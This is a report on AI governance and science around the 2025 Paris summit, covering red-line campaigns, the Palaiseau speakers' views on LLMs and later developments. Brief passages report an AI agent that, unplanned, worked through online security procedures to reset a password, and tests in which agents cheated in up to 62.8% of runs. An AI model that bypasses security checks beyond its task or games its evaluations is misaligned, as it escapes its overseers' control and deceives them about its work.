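Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a January 2026 webinar for IASEAI members, quotes Russell as saying that technology companies have 20 trillion dollars of capital behind them, but that IASEAI's position is much closer to what most people think. He cited polls showing public concern about jobs, children and superintelligent systems. People who tell pollsters they are worried may not support a particular law, and may care more about other things when they vote. Still, the polls are evidence that concern extends beyond AI safety specialists.

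Lusinchi thought the calls for safeguards lacked influence because industry lobbyists and governments pursuing national advantage drowned them out. If she was right, inviting more sceptics to the OECD would have improved the discussion but made little difference to the result.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, several people from the conference took part in a more specific campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa announced it at a UN meeting in New York marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. Red lines here are things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for. The campaign's press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) argued that separate national rules cannot manage a technology that crosses borders, and that only an international agreement would be enough.

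The campaign was more precise than IASEAI's call in that it had named supporters and a timetable. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that more than 70 organisations backed it, along with former presidents and ministers from countries including Italy, Colombia and Taiwan. Under the timetable, governments would draft the red lines and scientists would publish verifiable standards. International forums would then endorse the red lines by 2026, and negotiations on a binding treaty would follow. eWeek describes these steps as suggested pathways, not demands, so the campaign, like IASEAI's call, left governments a good deal of freedom.

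Some of the same people and organisations were involved in both efforts. Russell, like Ressa, supported the campaign, and his statement in its press release nearly repeats his remark in Paris about the biggest event in human history. Tegmark's talk at the IASEAI conference had been about red lines. The French Center for AI Safety organised the campaign with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Nicolas Moës, who directs The Future Society, had spoken at the OECD, and Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

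The campaign's supporters also presented it at AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings for governments, companies and researchers. Two co-founders of The Future Society started the series, which first met around the Paris summit. According to Communications of the ACM, the second meeting, in New York, had a panel on red lines and a keynote by Yoshua Bengio.

The simpler explanation for this is that a fairly small group of people had similar aims in February and September and kept working together, not that the call to action led to the Red Lines campaign. Many of them also signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, an appeal from The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Its supporters include Bengio, Kate Crawford, Ressa and Russell, who is listed as president of IASEAI. Its request for urgent government action is closer to IASEAI's general requests than to its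 specific ones.

### What IASEAI did in 2026

IASEAI's own requests became more concrete. By the January webinar, its Council had cut about 50 proposals down to a shorter list. According to Stellar Moments, the policy priorities were:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a person
- privacy for conversations with AI, including a ban on using them for training
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
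- red lines for behaviour such as self-replication or advice on biological weapons, with proof of compliance before release
- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent

A legislator could turn most of these into a bill more easily than a request to prevent disruption. Some do not need legislation. For example, IASEAI was considering a rule on weapons for its own members, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Helen McElhinney, director of the CDAC Network, chairs a working group on the right to know, which also covers people's right to learn when AI is shaping decisions about them.

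Russell suggested that the strictness of a red line should depend on the harm. An AI system impersonating a person once a month might be tolerable. For human extinction, he proposed a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million per year, or about one in a million over a century. Companies reply that they do not know how to meet any numerical limit on risk. Russell responded that nobody would accept this answer from the makers of nuclear power stations or medicines.

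Russell conceded, however, that nobody can yet calculate such a risk for a large language model, because nobody understands well enough how the models work. A government that applied the limit strictly would have to keep today's largest models off the market until that changed. Russell accepted this possibility, saying that training a giant "black box" may be the wrong way to build AI.

He had two other suggestions for enforcement. One was liability, which he called possibly the most powerful tool. If companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures. His example was the Boeing 737 Max, whose two crashes killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. Liability would not require regulators to understand the technology in depth, and it could work well for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for extinction because nobody would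 be left to sue.

The other was to build the checks into computer chips, which would run an AI program only if it came with a proof that it met the safety rules. Chips are easier to control than software, because anyone can copy software for nothing, while advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories. But someone has to write the proof before a chip can check it, so this proposal also depends on scientists understanding the models better than they do now.

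The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Russell spoke for IASEAI at an AI Safety Connect session there on 20 February and argued that AI safety needs coordinated international action because the harms cross borders. He also mentioned IASEAI's second conference, which began in Paris a few days later.

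That conference ran for three days at the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. It called the conference the most important AI governance meeting of the year, though there is little evidence that it influenced governments. Part of it was an ordinary research meeting, with papers on safe AI and a workshop on cooperation between disciplines, according to *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

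Five months after Ressa's announcement at the UN, the meeting still emphasised an "urgent need" for international red lines, according to *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre.

IASEAI has been fairly successful at getting access to international organisations. The OECD and UNESCO have hosted its conferences, and in January it was seeking accreditation with the UN and formal links with the standards body ISO. But these organisations mostly advise and coordinate, and only a parliament or a regulator can make a safety standard binding.

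### Which requests have become law

Governments have partly met the request for binding standards, though not because of IASEAI. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU adopted the act in 2024, before IASEAI incorporated. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The law grew out of a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also before IASEAI incorporated.

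Both laws are weaker than what Russell wants. Neither makes developers prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, and the Californian law lets each company write its own framework. China also has binding rules, and it too began regulating before the call. Russell called its regulation perhaps the strictest in the world. According to Knott's slides, a Chinese speaker in Paris said that some of the country's AI laws borrow from the EU's.

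The clearest step on global cooperation is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives governments evidence but cannot impose rules. Secretary-General António Guterres announced in February 2026 that 40 experts had been confirmed, according to Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). Gill, who had spoken at the IASEAI conference, coordinates the panel's secretariat, according to the United Nations. His role is not evidence that the conference influenced the panel, because governments had already agreed to create it in September 2024, in the UN's Global Digital Compact.

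Governments fund research more through budgets than through laws, and without an agreed starting year or amount, almost any increase would count as meeting the request. No legislator is known to have cited the call, and no law is known to have used its wording, so there is little basis for crediting it with any of these measures.

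## What did speakers at the Palaiseau conference say AI could and could not do?

The best-known scientists in Palaiseau thought the AI industry was relying on the wrong technology. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Michael Jordan, the conference's chair, doubted that large language models would lead to human-like intelligence. LeCun thought the models lacked a representation of the physical world, and Schölkopf thought they lacked an understanding of causes. Jordan thought the whole field paid too little attention to how people and machines interact in groups. Other speakers showed what AI had already achieved in biology and mathematics, partly with methods that LeCun wanted to abandon.

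### The programme

Institut Polytechnique de Paris counted 94 speakers, 12 plenary sessions, 9 keynotes, 7 symposiums and 9 round tables, with more than 3,800 people attending. The advance programme, which had eight symposiums, looked like this:

| Date | Morning | Afternoon and evening |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Talks by Eric Xing, Emmanuel Candès and Asuman Özdağlar; round table on where foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) are leading | Symposiums on generative AI, foundation models, language models and trustworthy AI; talks by Schölkopf and LeCun; fireside chat |
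| 7 February | Symposiums on sustainability, the mathematics of machine learning, health and education | Talks by Jordan, Yoshua Bengio, Danielle Allen, Erik Brynjolfsson and Philippe Aghion; round table on living in a world built on AI |

The organisers seem to have moved Jordan's keynote forward a day. Dawn quotes him speaking on the 6th, and *AI, Science, and Society* (Correia, 2025), a blog post by an education researcher who watched online, also lists his keynote that day. Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in his plenary.

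The most detailed account of the talks is by Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at the École Polytechnique. The Chinese portal NetEase republished it as *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. The account is more reliable on what speakers talked about than on who said what. For example, it credits both Schölkopf and LeCun with comparing language models to a Scrabble champion who won in French by memorising words without speaking the language.

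### LeCun on why predicting text is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. LeCun thought this procedure had a built-in flaw. In slides from the year before, he assumed that each new token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers (LeCun 2024). If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and an answer of 500 tokens has a chance of less than 1%. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, LeCun warned in Palaiseau of "exponential divergence".

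The arithmetic is right but rests on doubtful assumptions. A model can write a wrong line and correct it a few lines later, as people do. Errors then do not simply accumulate, and a long answer can even be more reliable than a short one because it leaves room for checking.

LeCun also argued that text contains too little information. He said that a four-year-old has seen more data than the largest language models, based on two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte per second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 11 hours a day would take in about 115 terabytes in four years. This figure probably overstates what the child learns, since most moments look almost the same as the one before. Children who are blind from birth also learn to reason, so sight can't be essential, although touch and hearing may replace it.

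LeCun wanted AI to use all this to learn a "world model", which predicts the result of an action. In the usual notation, it estimates P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of a new state *s*′ given the present state *s* and an action *a*. Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had argued for world models that morning. Correia reports that Xing said language models were poorly equipped for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as swimming or getting through traffic.

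LeCun thought it was a mistake to try to build a world model by training a system to generate the next frames of a video. At a Meta event in Paris around the same time, he gave the example of a room where only half is visible. heise's *Meta's head of AI* quotes his point that nobody can predict what the other half contains. A system that has to fill in every pixel ends up guessing at details it cannot know.

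His alternative was the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, summarises the start of a video as a list of numbers, and an encoder does the same for what happens next. Another network tries to predict the second summary from the first. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, the summary can include where the ball comes out and leave out the pattern on the carpet. Giving every video the same summary would make every prediction perfect but useless, so the training also has to keep the summaries informative. Extra variables stand for what is unknown, so that one beginning can have several possible continuations.

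A robot with such a model could predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that would bring it closest to its goal. In a passage of the talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun also listed memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning as requirements. He wanted systems to be safe by design, whereas developers of language models rely on fine-tuning, which is additional training after the main training.

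Meta had some evidence for this approach four months later. Its researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it the effects of actions. According to the abstract that Language Log reproduces, robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects when given a picture of the goal, although the team had collected no data from those robots. Moving objects on a table is still far from human-level intelligence.

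LeCun told the students in the audience, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" He wanted researchers to abandon generative models and also reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He had just accused his opponents of having financial interests, and HEC Paris pointed out that he worked for a company betting on AI smart glasses, which need the kind of visual understanding he was recommending. His employer's interest doesn't make his argument wrong.

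### Schölkopf on causes

Language models learn which words and facts go together. Schölkopf argued that AI also needs to learn what causes what. Low air pressure, for instance, lowers the needle of a barometer and brings storms, so the needle is a good predictor of storms, but pushing it down by hand will not make it rain. A system that has learned only the correlation cannot tell whether the needle fell because of low pressure or because someone pushed it.

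According to Mateos Vicente, Schölkopf started from the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not one of its effects. Once you know the air pressure, the barometer tells you nothing more about the storm. The joint probability then splits into one factor per variable:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

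Schölkopf added the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which each factor describes a separate part of the world. If somebody drops the barometer, only the factor for the needle changes. A system that stores the factors separately has to relearn just that factor, whereas a system that has learned only the link between needle and storm has to start again. He therefore expected causal models to work better in new situations.

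Schölkopf's main example came from astronomy. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star's brightness dips slightly, but faults in the telescope can produce very similar dips. He described using AI to model the instrument's effects and subtract them. One way is to compare many stars recorded by the same telescope. The stars are light years apart and can't affect each other, so anything odd that their brightness curves share must come from the instrument. He linked this work to the search for water on K2-18b, a planet outside the solar system.

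Data alone often do not reveal causes. If two things are correlated, "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit the observations equally well, and researchers need an experiment or an extra assumption to decide between them. Astronomers have such an assumption because they know how stars and telescopes work, but it is much harder to find one for everything a general-purpose chatbot might be asked about. Schölkopf favoured combining causal principles with existing methods. According to HEC Paris, he called language models "cultural learners" that learn from stories and tell them, and thought this was already a huge achievement.

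### Jordan on markets and collective intelligence

Jordan aimed his remark about "hype and hysteria" at the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had claimed that AGI was close. Jordan had worked on machine learning since the 1980s and thought the conversation would be much more sober if people still called it machine learning. HEC Paris quotes him calling it "nonsense" that companies could take all human knowledge for free, build a super-AGI from it and save humanity.

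Jordan's reason was partly economic. Even a system trained on everything ever written cannot determine what a particular person wants this evening, because that depends on their situation and who they have just talked to. Economists make a similar argument for markets, in which prices combine knowledge that no single planner has. Jordan therefore wanted AI researchers to study groups of people and machines that exchange things, and to ask which arrangements make everyone better off.

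École Polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025) reports that Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute, speaking in the symposium on trustworthy AI, talked about navigation apps that send too many drivers down the same clear road. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If an app sends everyone down the first road because it looks empty, the journey takes 30 minutes, while the other road would have taken 10. If 500 drivers take each road, everybody arrives in 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching, which economists call an equilibrium. Finding it is different from making better predictions, because the app has to consider what all the drivers will do, including how they will react to its own advice.

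Jordan's argument about personal context is weaker than his argument about equilibria. An assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and location would know a good deal about what they want, and it could ask about the rest. Jordan said he did not want AI to know such things. But according to Mateos Vicente, he also said in the fireside chat that he wanted an assistant that did things for him, which would be hard without that information.

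### The fireside chat

Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the Collège de France, joined LeCun, Schölkopf and Jordan for the chat that closed the first day. Mateos Vicente also lists Özdağlar, of MIT, as a participant. The discussion was more about society than architecture. Mallat worried that a few very large companies would control the models and use them in their own interests. He also argued that social science should try to understand human systems, not just predict them, a criticism close to Schölkopf's point about causes.

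LeCun saw no reason to fear a flood of AI-generated information, because people choose what they read, and he expected AI to make people more intelligent. Schölkopf feared that people would become intellectually lazy and read summaries instead of the originals. Jordan thought that some bias was unavoidable and even useful, and Mallat replied that bias was fine as long as a monopoly did not choose it for everybody. They also disagreed about when governments should regulate.

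### AI in biology and mathematics

Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind presented the least controversial success, AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a competition called CASP by predicting shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold won clearly in 2020. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* the next year that its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Barral mentioned uses in designing drugs, developing malaria vaccines and breaking down plastic.

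Jean-Philippe Vert, of the French companies Owkin and Bioptimus, and Karim Beguir, head of InstaDeep, talked about models that treat DNA and proteins as a language. Such a model is trained to fill in hidden parts of a sequence. Researchers can then use the numerical descriptions it builds for other tasks, such as estimating whether a mutation is harmful. InstaDeep's best-known example, the Nucleotide Transformer, has up to 2.5 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 3,202 human genomes and those of 850 other species. Bioptimus had used a related approach to train a model on tissue images from more than 500,000 microscope slides. Their longer-term aim was a "digital twin" of a cell that would predict how a small change in DNA alters an organism. This was still a hope in February 2025, and predicting the effect of a change is a causal question of the kind Schölkopf thought these methods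 handled badly.

Candès, a statistician at Stanford, presented a mathematical reasoning model that, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris, needed 1,000 times less training data. The organisers did not name it, but it was almost certainly s1, which Candès and his colleagues had released a week earlier. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned an existing language model on just 1,000 selected questions with worked reasoning. To make the model reason for longer, they added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and it often corrected a mistake. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Longer reasoning raised its score on one American competition, the AIME, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

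The "1,000 times" can only refer to the last stage of training, because the underlying model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had already learned from trillions of tokens, and a Google model had written the worked reasoning. So s1 showed that a language model may already have much of the ability it needs and that a small amount of training can bring it out. The word "Wait" is also a problem for LeCun's arithmetic, which assumes that a model never recovers from an error.

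Candès also worked on how scientists can use AI predictions that are sometimes wrong. *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?* (Candès, 2025), a set of slides from that October, explains one method with satellite images of the Amazon. Suppose an AI system estimates from 10,000 images that 12% of the forest has gone. Experts then check 200 of the images, chosen at random, and find that the AI overestimates by two percentage points on average. Subtracting the error gives 10%, with a margin of uncertainty that is statistically valid however inaccurate the AI is. A more accurate AI makes the margin smaller. In one test, a language model alone misjudged news articles' stance on global warming about 25% of the time. When experts labelled the articles where the model was least certain, the error fell below 5%, and they still saved 28% of the labelling work.

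Ece Kamar of Microsoft described an AI agent that was given an ordinary task and, without anyone planning it, worked its way through online security procedures to reset a password. She recommended better testing and human oversight.

### Smaller models and energy

The symposium on sustainability covered both how AI could help the environment and how it harms it. Ricardo Vinuesa of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology said that AI could help with 79% of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The figure matches a 2020 study he led, in which experts also judged that AI could hinder 35% of the targets. The 79% counts targets that AI might help with, which does not mean that AI would achieve them. Vinuesa also warned that information technology could use 20% of the world's electricity by 2030.

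David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, compared the largest models to elephants, which get the headlines, and small specialised ones to bees, which are often better at jobs such as analysing satellite images or managing a power grid. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face presented the AI Energy Score, which measures how much energy different models use for the same task. Greentech Innovation's *Global Summit for Action on AI* (2025) lists her, Thomas Le Goff and Ann Nowé among the speakers.

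David Cox of IBM forecast that demand for computing could exceed the world's energy production by 2035 or 2040. This can't happen, because electricity would become too expensive long before then, so the forecast is better understood as a warning that the growth rate of early 2025 could not continue. He proposed small, open models for particular purposes, which IBM sells, because a company's office software does not need to handle advanced physics. LeCun called the concern exaggerated and expected competition to make AI more efficient. Kate Crawford was disputing that argument at the OECD with the Jevons paradox.

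Vicky Kalogeiton, who presented her work on video generation in Palaiseau, gave two other reasons for small models a year later in HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks if AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust*. She said that a robot cannot carry a very big model, and that smaller datasets make it easier to trace where the training material came from.

### The reported consensus on AGI

The organisers later reported a consensus that AGI did not yet exist and might never exist "in its classical definition". Hardly anyone claimed in February 2025 that AGI already existed. Altman and Amodei also thought it was still to come, and Amodei suggested 2026 at the earliest.

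The second half is a doubtful summary even of the main speakers. Jordan said that AGI "will happen someday, I don't say it won't". LeCun objected to the term because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he wanted to build machines as intelligent as people. He says in his September 2025 slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (Le Cun, 2025), that good digital assistants will require that level of intelligence. Bengio discussed how to get AGI without building autonomous agents, according to the energy company ENGIE's *AI Action Summit 2025*, which suggests that he thinks AGI is possible. These speakers did agree that larger language models alone would not be enough.

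Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM had speakers at the conference, but none of the 20 people the organisers featured on its website worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose forecasts Jordan was attacking. No account of the conference mentions a vote or a survey.

### How the claims look in December 2026

LeCun's claim about accumulating errors has held up worst. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI published the mathematical manuscripts, all by a single unreleased model, in October 2026. About 45% came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026). Such a proof can run to thousands of steps, and the computer rejects it if any step is wrong, so LeCun's formula would predict almost no successes. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the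 hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. LeCun's advice to drop reinforcement learning looks equally poor, since developers have kept using it to train their strongest models.

LeCun has since used different examples to reach the same conclusion. He had left Meta by November 2025, according to IP Paris' *Global AI Insights* (2025). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that "AI sucks". In his slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026) accepts that AI can prove theorems and asks where his domestic robot and fully self-driving car are.

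This part of his case has held up better. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far more than LeCun's argument would suggest for a language model, but 39 failures is still a lot for a household robot. The result does not show whether JEPA would do better. No one has tested his claim that training on text alone will never produce human intelligence, because leading models now learn from images and sound too.

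He was also partly right that language models would keep making things up. Artificial Analysis found in November that, in one test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. But the rate for one version of Google's Gemini 4 was only 4% in October, so predicting tokens does not inevitably cause the problem.

Jordan's statement that "humans are way smarter than machines" is no longer true of mathematics. His interest in groups seems to have held up better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four situations with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had their own AI agent than when one agent served everybody. This supports his view that researchers have to study the whole system, but it is some evidence against his hope that interaction will create value for all. Kamar's password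 story was also a good guide to how later agents behaved. In tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, leading agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

Language models have improved greatly since the conference without the separate causal mechanisms that Schölkopf described, so most of that progress did not require them. They may still be necessary for reliable science, where identifying the wrong cause can ruin a result. It is also too early to judge the hopes for new medicines. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine began a late-stage trial of a drug found with AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years.

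AI systems can prove new theorems but often fail at simple physical tasks, so they do not yet match people in every area, as AGI would. The claim that AGI may never be built cannot be refuted until someone builds it, but it has become harder to defend. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has long expected rapid progress, estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

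## What did the Palaiseau conference want governments to do?

The Palaiseau conference apparently issued no joint statement. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris programme ends with a closing speech and has no session for agreeing on recommendations, and the organisers' 10 February summary mentions no common text. This was probably deliberate. Thierry Coulhon, the institute's president, said in an interview published on the second day (News Tank, *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité »*, 2025) that the conference would look at society from a scientific point of view and leave geopolitics to the summit.

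The requests came from individual speakers, although the organisers also reported a majority view in favour of open-source AI. Michael Jordan wanted regulators to look at how whole markets behave. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Philippe Aghion wanted policies that would turn AI into economic growth. Yann LeCun wanted governments to leave research and open models alone, and Danielle Allen wanted citizens to have more power over technology.

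### Jordan on regulating equilibria

According to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Jordan wanted governments to regulate the equilibria of sociotechnical systems rather than the algorithms inside them. A sociotechnical system is software together with the people and companies that use it. It is in equilibrium, like the traffic in Moritz Hardt's example, when nobody could gain by acting differently on their own. Because people react to an algorithm, it can have good effects in one market and bad effects in another, so a regulator may learn little from inspecting the code.

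Jordan's example in his July 2025 essay *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* is a market for personal data. A platform provides a service, learns about its users and sells what it learns to a buyer, such as an advertiser. The platform can protect users by adding random noise to the data, but the buyer will then pay less. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game in four steps. Platforms decide whether to enter the market and how much noise to add, the user decides which platforms to join, the platforms set prices for the data, and the buyer decides which data to buy.

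A much simpler version shows why the equilibrium matters. Suppose two platforms each offer a service worth €4 to a user and earn €3 per user from it. Platform A costs €2 per user to run and platform B costs €5. Each can also sell the user's exact data for €6, which costs the user €3 in lost privacy. Adding noise to the data halves both the price and the privacy loss.

| Rule | Platform A | Platform B | User's net benefit |
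|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Sells exact data | Sells exact data | €8 − €6 = €2 |
| Ban on selling data | Stays, sells nothing | Closes | €4 |
| Minimum noise for both | Sells noisy data | Sells noisy data | €8 − €3 = €5 |
| Ban for A, minimum noise for B | Stays, sells nothing | Sells noisy data | €8 − €1.50 = €6.50 |

Under the ban, B closes because it cannot cover its costs without selling data, so the user loses a service, even though the ban seems to protect users best. Inspecting the algorithms would not help the regulator choose a rule, since A and B could be running identical software. The regulator would have to find out the platforms' costs, the price of the data, how much a buyer can infer about a user, and which platforms would close.

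Fallah and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their full model. A ban is best for users only if every platform can survive without selling data. In a mixed market, users do better with a minimum level of noise, and better still if the low-cost platforms face a ban. More competition helps the data buyer but does not necessarily help users.

Jordan's slogan exaggerates the difference from ordinary regulation, though. The best rule in the paper still requires some platforms' software to add noise. A regulator could use the equilibrium to choose the rule, but would still have to check that companies follow it. The regulator would also need to know what everybody in the market wants and what their costs are, and companies have reasons to mislead it. Platform A, for example, could escape the ban by pretending that its running costs are as high as B's.

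Jordan illustrates his answer to this second problem with an agency that approves self-driving vehicles. Suppose 5% of unsafe vehicles pass its test by luck, and approval is worth €100 million. If the test costs €1 million, a company that knows its vehicle is unsafe will still apply, because it gains €4 million on average. If the test costs €10 million, the same company loses €5 million on average and will stay away. A company whose safe vehicle has an 80% chance of passing gains €70 million on average at the higher price, so it will still apply. In Jordan's more general version, the agency offers a menu of prices and payoffs, and companies use their private knowledge to choose from it.

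This works when companies know how safe their products are, but it does not stop a company that wrongly believes its vehicle is safe. Some harms also have little to do with equilibrium. If a chatbot helps one person make a biological weapon, it hardly matters how its other users behave.

In his *Acceptance speech* for a BBVA Foundation award in June 2025, Jordan said that regulation of AI "will be needed", but complained that the debate often goes straight to rules about what algorithms may do. His vehicle agency would approve products before sale, much like the drug regulator that Max Tegmark recommended at the OECD.

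### Brynjolfsson and Aghion on growth

Brynjolfsson, of Stanford University, told the conference that technology alone would not create growth and that governments had to support it with education and public investment. His best-known evidence comes from a US customer service firm that gave its staff an AI assistant to suggest replies. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that the productivity of staff with the assistant rose by 14% in the first month and by about 25% after three months.

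That study shows AI can speed up a job, but the firm achieved this without any new public policy. The history of electricity, which Aghion and Bunel use, supports Brynjolfsson better. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with an electric motor changed little. Productivity rose only in the 1910s, about 30 years after the invention, when each machine had its own small motor and managers could rearrange the factory floor.

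One could object that factory owners paid for most of that reorganisation themselves. Economists usually reply that companies spend too little on general training because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. This is a good argument for public spending on education but a weaker one for subsidising companies' own AI projects.

Aghion, of the Collège de France, was more optimistic and stressed that AI speeds up the search for new ideas. He had co-chaired the French government's AI commission with Anne Bouverot, the summit's envoy. In their note, he and Bunel first assumed that AI would resemble earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth would be 1.3 percentage points higher for a decade if AI matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 points higher if it matched digital technology in the United States around 2000.

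They then used a formula from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that multiplies four numbers. Their result was ten times his.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
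| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

This is a big difference for a government. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year, so their estimate would more than double it, while Acemoglu's would barely raise it.

Both columns have weak entries. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, as Cunningham (2025) notes in a comparison of economists' forecasts. That figure is the product of Acemoglu's first two numbers. The second comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, so using it means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel allow for falling costs, but their 60% is a share of tasks, and they must assume that those tasks make up a similar share of GDP. Their 40% includes a 55.8% gain for programmers on a task that Acemoglu considered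 too narrow to count.

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* gives a range in between, of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. A later estimate is that AI will add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's notice for a lecture by Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College. The estimate is based on recent investment in software, research and similar assets, so it gives some support to Brynjolfsson's view that the gains depend on what countries invest alongside AI.

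The results so far don't settle the argument. A May review from the École Normale Supérieure (2026) cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who found that since the release of ChatGPT, US labour productivity had grown about 0.7 points a year faster than its pre-pandemic trend. That is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68, but theirs was for the effect of AI alone, and much else changed after the pandemic.

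In Palaiseau, Aghion emphasised that AI could help to produce ideas, an effect that none of his and Bunel's figures include. They thought this could raise growth permanently, whereas the gains from automating existing work would stop once every company had adopted AI. They also noted a practical obstacle, that laboratories still have to test the millions of new materials an AI system can suggest. Mathematics doesn't have this obstacle when a computer can check the proofs, which may be why AI has advanced so quickly there since the conference.

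Aghion and Bunel mainly asked governments for stronger competition policy. They blamed the disappointing growth that followed the digital boom partly on lax rules, which let Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft grow until they discouraged new companies from entering the market. With AI, they argued, these companies are dominant from the start, because a few firms control the data and computing power that newcomers need.

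### Open models and concentrated power

According to the organisers, a majority of the scientists in Palaiseau wanted AI models to be open-source and transparent so that a few large technology companies would not become too powerful. HEC Paris called this a consensus, but neither account mentions a vote. The developer of an open model publishes at least its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it.

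LeCun argued that a few companies in the United States or China must not control culture and knowledge. DeepSeek's success had just alarmed American investors, and he feared that the rivalry between the two countries would lead governments to ban the release of open models. He said that keeping the science secret would be a "huge mistake". Heise reports that at the summit itself he asked governments to support open-source AI. His employer, Meta, had built its AI strategy on giving away its Llama models.

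The main objection to releasing models openly is that nobody can take a release back. If OpenAI finds that its chatbot helps people make biological weapons, it can change the model or block the users. Meta could not do this with copies of Llama on other people's computers. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

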